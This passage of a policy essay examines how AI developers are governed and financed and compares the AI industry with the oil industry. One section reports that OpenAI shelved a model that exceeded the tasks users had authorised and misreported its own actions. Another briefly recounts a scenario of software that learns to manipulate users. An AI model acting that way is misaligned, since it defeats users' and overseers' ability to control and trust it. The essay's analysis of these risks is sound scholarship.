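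The trustees appoint their own successors to one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque but says it can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, but the trust's founding agreement was not public. loops presumed that the agreement allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. An outsider could not judge the trustees' independence without knowing how large that majority was and whether the founders could assemble it.

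### Companies under their founders' control

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable trust. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes in Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

| Developer | Who can elect most of the directors | Public benefit corporation? |
|---|---|---|
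| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | No |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a possible employee vote on one seat | Yes |

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that supervoting shares are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. With that protection, Zuckerberg could delay a dangerous model for a year without any investor being able to remove him, but he could also release it over the objections of every other shareholder. Founder control makes safety depend on one or two people's judgment, so it is good only if they give other people's losses far more weight than the law requires.

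Investors seem willing to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The figures show that a company can usually deny shareholders a say and still sell them shares, but they do not prove that founder control raises profits, since promising companies may find it easier to demand these terms.

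### Critics of the public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation has more freedom to refuse money than an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have broken the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on the public.

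However, they do not have to reach any particular answer. Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each should get. In the model, a board could give outsiders a weight of 1% or 100% and claim in either case to have balanced everyone's interests. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

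The people who would suffer L also cannot enforce the duty unless they own enough stock. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over a failure to balance the interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did by May 2024, about a year after Musk founded it as a public benefit corporation in Nevada.

Disclosure could help, but so far it favours investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti, whose own register lists 103 harms and risks from AI, wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" as well. Basis Point Insight's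 *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* goes further by proposing to require AI companies with this status to publish detailed yearly reports and have independent experts audit them. Either document would be more useful if it included the level of risk the board was willing to accept.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It begins with the race to make money from AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within a few months of the release, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. "Amoral drift" is the tendency of a company with ethical aims to give them up as commercial pressure grows. Each new investor, and each employee paid in shares, gives the company another reason to choose profit over those aims when they conflict. The drift can therefore happen without any one person making a bad decision.

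Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They find only one earlier example of this arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and say its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

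Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social values after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Several American states then sold their investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever transferred the Israeli business to a local owner, who continued selling in the settlements.

The comparison is a fair warning that guardians can be expensive and ineffective. But it applies less well to Anthropic's trust, because Unilever could get round a subsidiary's board, whereas the trust elects directors of the parent company. One case also cannot show that such arrangements usually fail. The objection to self-appointment is stronger, because the trustees answer to neither the investors nor the public they are supposed to protect.

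### The pressure to earn

Anthropic and its existing shareholders raised about $107 billion in November, with $81 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. An option for the banks to buy more shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion. After fees and payments to existing shareholders, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale, according to a KSL headline.

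The companies have already promised much of this money to suppliers. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future leases alone. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. The company would need to grow enormously to pay for everything it has ordered, and a company that must grow that fast will find it harder to postpone a product.

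The seven private buyers received shares without general voting rights, but some suppliers also have influence over Anthropic through contracts that set the conditions for further financing. For example, AMD will provide up to another $2.5 billion as Anthropic installs its chips. Zinner finds no proof that suppliers have used these contracts to pressure Anthropic.

In the short term, though, the offering makes caution easier. Suppose postponing a model for three months cost Anthropic 25% of its revenue for that period, or $4.2 billion. The offering would cover that loss almost 28 times, so lack of cash would be a poor excuse for releasing a dangerous model in 2027. Anthropic would be more likely to release one for fear of losing customers and researchers to a rival, a risk that cash can't eliminate.

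### Shareholders, insurers and courts

Shareholder resolutions have little chance of making the leading companies safer. If every public shareholder of Anthropic backed a resolution to delay its next model, the founders could still defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. At Meta, a resolution that everyone except Zuckerberg supported would get about 39% of the vote. A resolution can still embarrass a company. At Apple, which has no controlling founder, more than a third of the votes in February 2024 supported a union's request for a report on how the company used AI. Apple's board would not have had to act even if a majority had voted for the report, since most such resolutions are only advisory.

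Investors bought shares in Anthropic's offering despite extreme warnings, as the model predicts for people who can lose only their stake. Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models do a growing share of its safety research and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

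Insurance could make the company pay for part of L in advance. An insurer covering a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would have to charge at least $1 billion a year, and would probably offer a discount for better safeguards. Anthropic could afford that. But a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster would cost at least $10 billion a year to insure, and no insurer could pay the claim. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

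The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor owners to carry private insurance, and they now also share the cost of a large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything above that. A similar law for AI could make developers pay for each other's accidents, which would give them a reason to report a careless competitor. It would still cover only a small part of the worst losses.

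Lawsuits have the same limit. A company with $117 billion in new money could pay for a $1 billion accident, so the threat of a lawsuit should make it careful about accidents of that size, if victims can prove which model was responsible. Anthropic takes the threat seriously enough to have warned investors that people might use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. But if a disaster's damages exceed the company's whole value, additional liability does not deter it further, and only a decision before the release can protect the public.

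### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the next month. It expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

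Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are especially dangerous together, because people have little chance to correct a model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it.

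OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence that a company under commercial pressure can decide not to release a model. OpenAI had strong competitors and had spent money on the model, and no law required it to stop. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

The sacrifice was probably modest, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers already had a new model to buy, and Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An AI that ignores instructions and lies about it would also have annoyed paying customers. In the model's terms, E was high enough that OpenAI could have cancelled the release even if it gave the public's losses no weight. Anthropic's costly refusal to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude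 is better evidence that a company will give up money on principle, because the Pentagon wanted Claude without those limits.

Neither case shows that a board can stop a chief executive. Jackson argues that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide, because the next company in its position may choose differently. The next chief executive may also choose differently. A board shows that it has this power only if it disagrees with management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and is still in office a year later.

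The most convincing case would therefore be a board that blocked a model its chief executive wanted to sell while a rival was already selling one as good. The danger would have to fall mainly on outsiders, so that fear of lawsuits or angry customers could not explain the decision. It would also be telling if Anthropic's trust replaced a director over safety against the founders' wishes and the employees accepted it.

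Outsiders might never learn of such a case, because companies rarely publish their boards' disagreements. Under the White House accord, companies should try to convene independent directors. Those directors could publish how many releases the board had delayed or refused, how much revenue the company expected to lose as a result, and whether the chief executive had agreed. This record would be more useful if the company set its highest acceptable risk in advance, because outsiders could then see whether it changed the limit when a profitable model exceeded it.

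## The comparison with the fossil fuel industry

People who doubt that AI companies will restrain themselves often compare them with oil companies. The comparison makes four claims about both industries:

- The companies keep the profits from their products.
- The harm falls on everyone, including people who never bought anything from them.
- The companies' own researchers know more about the danger than the public does.
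- The industry is powerful enough to delay rules against it.

If all four are true of AI, voluntary promises deserve little trust, and governments should act before the harm is obvious.

### Three versions

The blogger Scott Alexander used the comparison to criticize OpenAI in 2023, after the company published a statement on how it would handle AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and selling oil as usual until then. He thought OpenAI had likewise admitted the danger but put off most of its caution to a date it would choose itself. He wanted OpenAI to name the events that would trigger its promises, just as Exxon might bind itself by law to change course when warming passed 1.5°C.

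AI companies have since published thresholds of this kind. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it plans to slow down only if the whole industry does. OpenAI, however, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on safety tests, a step Alexander's imaginary Exxon would not have taken.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the large-scale harms of AI by who causes them and whether they meant to. One category is "willful indifference", in which a company expects its AI to harm society and allows the harm for profit or influence. The paper's example is a fictional firm whose software automatically tests ways to attract users. The software learns to make users cause problems for one another that only the firm's products can solve. Some employees object, but the firm never finds it convenient to change its profitable strategy.

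Critch and Russell mention oil under a different category of harm, the kind for which no single company is responsible. They point out that people built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulators. They fear that an AI industry could entrench itself much faster, especially if people came to depend on it for necessities. A law that punished one indifferent company would do little about such an industry.

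The third version comes from advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who asked for advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses oil and tobacco as lessons in what happens when companies control the evidence about their own products. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

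### What the oil companies knew

In 1968 scientists at the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet, melt ice caps and raise sea levels. The API had commissioned the work, and by 1979 it had a secret task force on climate science. An Exxon assessment that year predicted ice-free Arctic summers and drought in the American Southwest by the middle of the 21st century unless, among other changes, over 80% of recoverable fossil fuels stayed in the ground.

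In February 1980 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann briefed the task force, which included representatives of Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) reproduces one of his slides, on what would happen if fossil fuel production continued on its trend at the time.

| Warming | Year | Laurmann's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 2005 | Barely noticeable |
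| 2.5°C | 2038 | Major economic consequences |
| 5°C | 2067 | Globally catastrophic effects |

Laurmann said that 2.5°C of warming could stop world economic growth, and that replacing fossil fuels would probably take decades.

Six months later the API published a policy booklet, *Two Energy Futures*. In it, the API conceded that some scientists expected fossil fuels to warm the planet, but claimed that others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, were "more sanguine" because a cooling effect would counteract the warming. Sagan had written nearly the opposite. He and two colleagues had estimated that deforestation and spreading deserts might cool the Earth by another 1°C by 2100. That much cooling would require people to strip or ruin nearly all the land, and would still offset only part of the warming. The API also assured readers that a large expansion of coal for synthetic fuel would do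 "no significant damage to the environment".

Exxon's own forecasts of global warming were good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared all 16 known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, meaning that their difference from the observed warming was within the margin of error. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. In public, however, the company emphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

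Bommasani and colleagues describe this finding imprecisely when they write that Exxon modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". The percentages are the share of projections that came true, not the accuracy of a typical projection. Franta and two of the three Exxon researchers have advised on climate lawsuits, so they have a stake in the subject, but anyone can check the company documents in public archives.

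AI companies have a much larger knowledge advantage over outsiders than Exxon had. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did, and five of the 12 documents they used were papers in scientific journals. Exxon misled the public, but other climate scientists could discover what it knew. A university could build its own climate model in 1980, but it cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer allows it. Developers also disclose little about released models. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, developers' average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects on society.

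### An industry that advertises its dangers

Oil companies played down the risks of their product, while the heads of the leading AI companies have signed statements that AI could cause human extinction. Several people who commented on a draft of the California report made a related objection. They pointed out that AI companies publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and set their own limits, which makes them more cooperative than oil or tobacco companies were.

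In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) interprets the warnings as another way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions. Tobacco executives agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident. AI executives, by contrast, talk about future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril thinks this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it.

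The FRONTIER Act, the leading American bill, partly fits this account, since its emergency power would not cover a model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants. But Kayser-Bril has no internal document like the American Petroleum Institute's to show that executives planned the story, and suggests they more likely saw that it worked and kept telling it.

The private record suggests that AI executives' warnings are sincere. OpenAI's founders expressed worry about AGI in public and also in private emails from 2015 and 2016, when no government was about to regulate them. Oil executives, by contrast, reassured the public despite being warned in private. The emails cannot show what other executives intended in 2023, and warnings can also be good advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Whether or not it is sincere, a general warning does a company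 less harm than disclosing specific evidence, and the companies behave more like Exxon when they have such evidence. Anthropic, for example, warned investors about existential risk but kept much of METR's most informative evidence from the public.

### When the harm arrives

Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, whichever company's fuel produced it. Alexander acknowledges that AI is different. Nobody expected GPT-3 to hurt anyone, and a model may be harmless until it can escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. On this view, OpenAI could sell chatbots now and become careful later without hypocrisy.

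Alexander replies that even harmless chatbots reduce the time left to prepare for superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected it in about 2043, but after OpenAI's successes they moved the date to 2031. If they were right, researchers who had thought they had 20 years to learn to control it had only eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but his argument still applies if the acceleration was smaller. In this argument, speeding up AI is the equivalent of polluting, because each company that advances the field leaves everyone less time to prepare.

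OpenAI argued that gradual releases help people prepare, since researchers learn more from real systems than from speculation. Alexander answers that a company that believed this would release one model, wait for society to adapt, and then release the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch another chatbot the following February. A company might still hurry now to build a lead, so that it would have time to work on safety just before AI became dangerous. But leads in AI have usually lasted months, so the company may not gain much time.

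An essay in Resources (2026), the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, points out another difference in timing. The worst effects of climate change are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts expect a catastrophe within several years. Oil companies had most of the facts about climate change by 1980, and governments have been arguing about what to do ever since. If those experts are right, a delay that long would rule out any useful response to AI.

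The shorter period does give AI executives a stronger personal reason to be careful. An oil executive who was 55 when Laurmann gave his briefing would be 142 in 2067. An AI executive could expect to be alive when a catastrophe happened, and might die in it. But in the risk-threshold model from the previous section, fear for oneself closes only a small part of the gap between a company's interest and the public's.

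### A smaller and newer industry

Thousands of companies produce coal, oil and gas, and billions of people burn them. About eight developers are at or near the AI frontier, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. A government could station inspectors in every frontier laboratory in its territory, but it could not do the same for every oil well and car. Customers also depend less on AI so far. Giving up oil means replacing cars, furnaces and power stations, while most businesses operated without a frontier model a few years ago.

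These advantages may not last. Critch and Russell describe a future in which companies hand more and more management to AI because it is faster and cheaper. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, until they can mine, build and transport goods without human help. By the time people see that this system harms them, they rely on it for food and water. The story is speculative, but a milder version has happened with oil, and Barnett counted dependence on AI among the changes governments would find hard to reverse. The small number of developers also has a political drawback, because eight companies can agree on what they want from a government more easily than thousands can.

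### Money in politics

So far, AI companies have disagreed about regulation. In the 2026 midterm elections, most of the industry's money went to two rival networks of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

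Over a quarter of that money went to one primary in New York. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law called the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks for or against him. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

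Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) places AI companies in the tradition of "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma", which have spent lavishly on elections and lobbying for decades. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their backers gave before the midterms, including money that the recipients had not spent and money for groups that hide their donors. Determining whether the AI or oil industry tried harder to influence the election would require the oil industry's figures, counted in the same way. A direct comparison is possible with the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent $170 million, more than twice as much as the AI industry's, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). About half of the money from the largest crypto network backed candidates who lost.

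Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to officials between elections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Together they spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, more than half of their six-month total, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Google and Meta, which are older, still spend more, though they also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Google spent about $6.5 million in those six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

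These sums are tiny for these companies. Anthropic's spending on lobbying over half a year was about 0.02% of its revenue for the third quarter, so it could easily spend a hundred times as much. The companies' failure in the midterms is therefore weak evidence about their future power. Their division matters more, because AI companies funded both sides of the Bores campaign, whereas the American Petroleum Institute could speak for a whole industry in 1980. They disagree less about state laws, since Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden some of them. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI, so the industry has had the delay that oil companies worked for, whether or not its spending caused it.

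### Taxing the harm

Economists' standard remedy for pollution is a corrective tax, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, a tax of $100 a tonne leads companies to cut every tonne they can cut for less than $100. The government only has to know the damage, which is the same for every tonne, and not which factory can cut its emissions most cheaply.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines whether such taxes would work for AI. The taxes fit data centres best, because utilities already measure electricity and water use and neighbours already pay part of the cost. One Ohio utility told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Virginia has since approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

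Catastrophic risk is much harder to price. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The correct tax on a model would be $1 billion if it had a 0.01% chance of causing the disaster, and $100 billion if it had a 1% chance. Forecasters disagree too widely about AI risk for anyone to defend either figure. Faivre and Cen call the probabilities "inherently speculative". They also note that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, which is acceptable for a tonne of carbon but not for a model that might kill millions of people.

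The government would have to tax something it can measure instead. Each choice has a weakness.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or requests that customers buy | Public use | Misses training and use inside the company |
| Computing power that developers buy | Training and use | Developers can avoid it by owning their data centres |
| Electricity and water | Everything a data centre does | Hard to separate AI from other computing |
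| Profits above a threshold | The companies' gains | Does not target any particular harm |

A tax on tokens would miss a company's use of a new model for its own research, which is the stage outsiders see least. A tax on rented computing would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic but largely spare Google, which owns its chips. Even a tax on every training operation would weaken quickly. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally dangerous model a year later and pay a sixth of the tax. The tax would also be the same whether or not the developer tested the model carefully. Faivre and Cen suggest credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but to award them fairly, officials would need the same reliable safety tests that a licensing agency would need.

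A tax would be more useful for paying the regulators. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in the 2026 budget year. A 1% levy on OpenAI's planned computing budget of $50 billion would raise $500 million, or 50 times as much. Tobacco companies already pay fees that support their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. A tax could also pass the Senate as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes if opponents try to block them.

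### Lawsuits, disclosure and outside assessment

Lawsuits made the tobacco industry pay, but decades late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the main settlement, worth more than $200 billion over its first 25 years, came in 1998. Dozens of American cities, counties and states are now suing oil companies over what they knew about climate change. Liability should work better for AI in one respect, because the records of a closed model may show exactly what it did. Nobody can trace a flood to one company's fuel, since carbon dioxide from every source mixes in the air. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, but they are suited only to accidents that society can survive.

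Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside experts should have assessed the oil companies' findings so that officials could have acted on better evidence. History gives some reason to doubt this. Government scientists already had forecasts as good as Exxon's. In 2006 an official British assessment, the Stern Review, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world output a year and that preventing it would cost about 1%. Even that did not settle the matter, because officials lacked the will to act more than they lacked information.

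Outside assessment should therefore achieve more for AI than it would have for oil, because governments do lack information about AI. But the assessors need access and authority. In Critch and Russell's story, an employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot understand the software and no rule requires the firm to make it understandable, so they find no fault and the firm keeps harming its users. The audits under the White House accord could fail similarly, because the accord does not require a company to hold back a model that its auditor criticises.

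Disclosure has a related weakness. Exxon's scientists published in journals while the company spread doubt among the public, so a rule that only required publication would have changed little. Cigarette packets have carried a warning since 1966, but tobacco companies lobbied to keep it to one mild line. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want independent checks on what AI companies publish, and legal protection for employees who reveal what the companies leave out. An Exxon employee in 1980 could have shown that the API's booklet contradicted the industry's own briefing. Similarly, an AI company's staff are the people most likely to know if its safety report omits a bad result.

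### Sharing the profits

The essay in Resources takes four lessons from energy policy. Even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe justifies strong precautions, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about the climate in 2014. Communities should have a say in what companies build near them, and a share of the benefits. Governments should save part of the industry's profits in a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil money. Governments should also prepare for job losses, for example with wage insurance and retraining.

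The advice on local benefits could help the companies immediately, because local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of planned data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a public wealth fund. But sharing the profits, like government ownership of shares, could make AI harder to restrain. According to the essay, coal, oil and gas have strong support where they pay for schools and well-paid jobs, despite the damage to health and the environment. If every household received a yearly payment from AI profits, a regulator who suspended a leading model would reduce voters' income.

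A government could reduce this danger by investing the fund outside the AI industry. It would tax AI companies' profits, buy a broad range of other assets and pay households only from the returns. Suspending a model would then reduce what went into the fund that year, but would hardly change the payments. Norway's fund works much like this. It invests abroad, and the government spends only about the expected return. Norway still produces oil, so such a fund removes one reason to protect an industry but leaves others, such as jobs and tax revenue.
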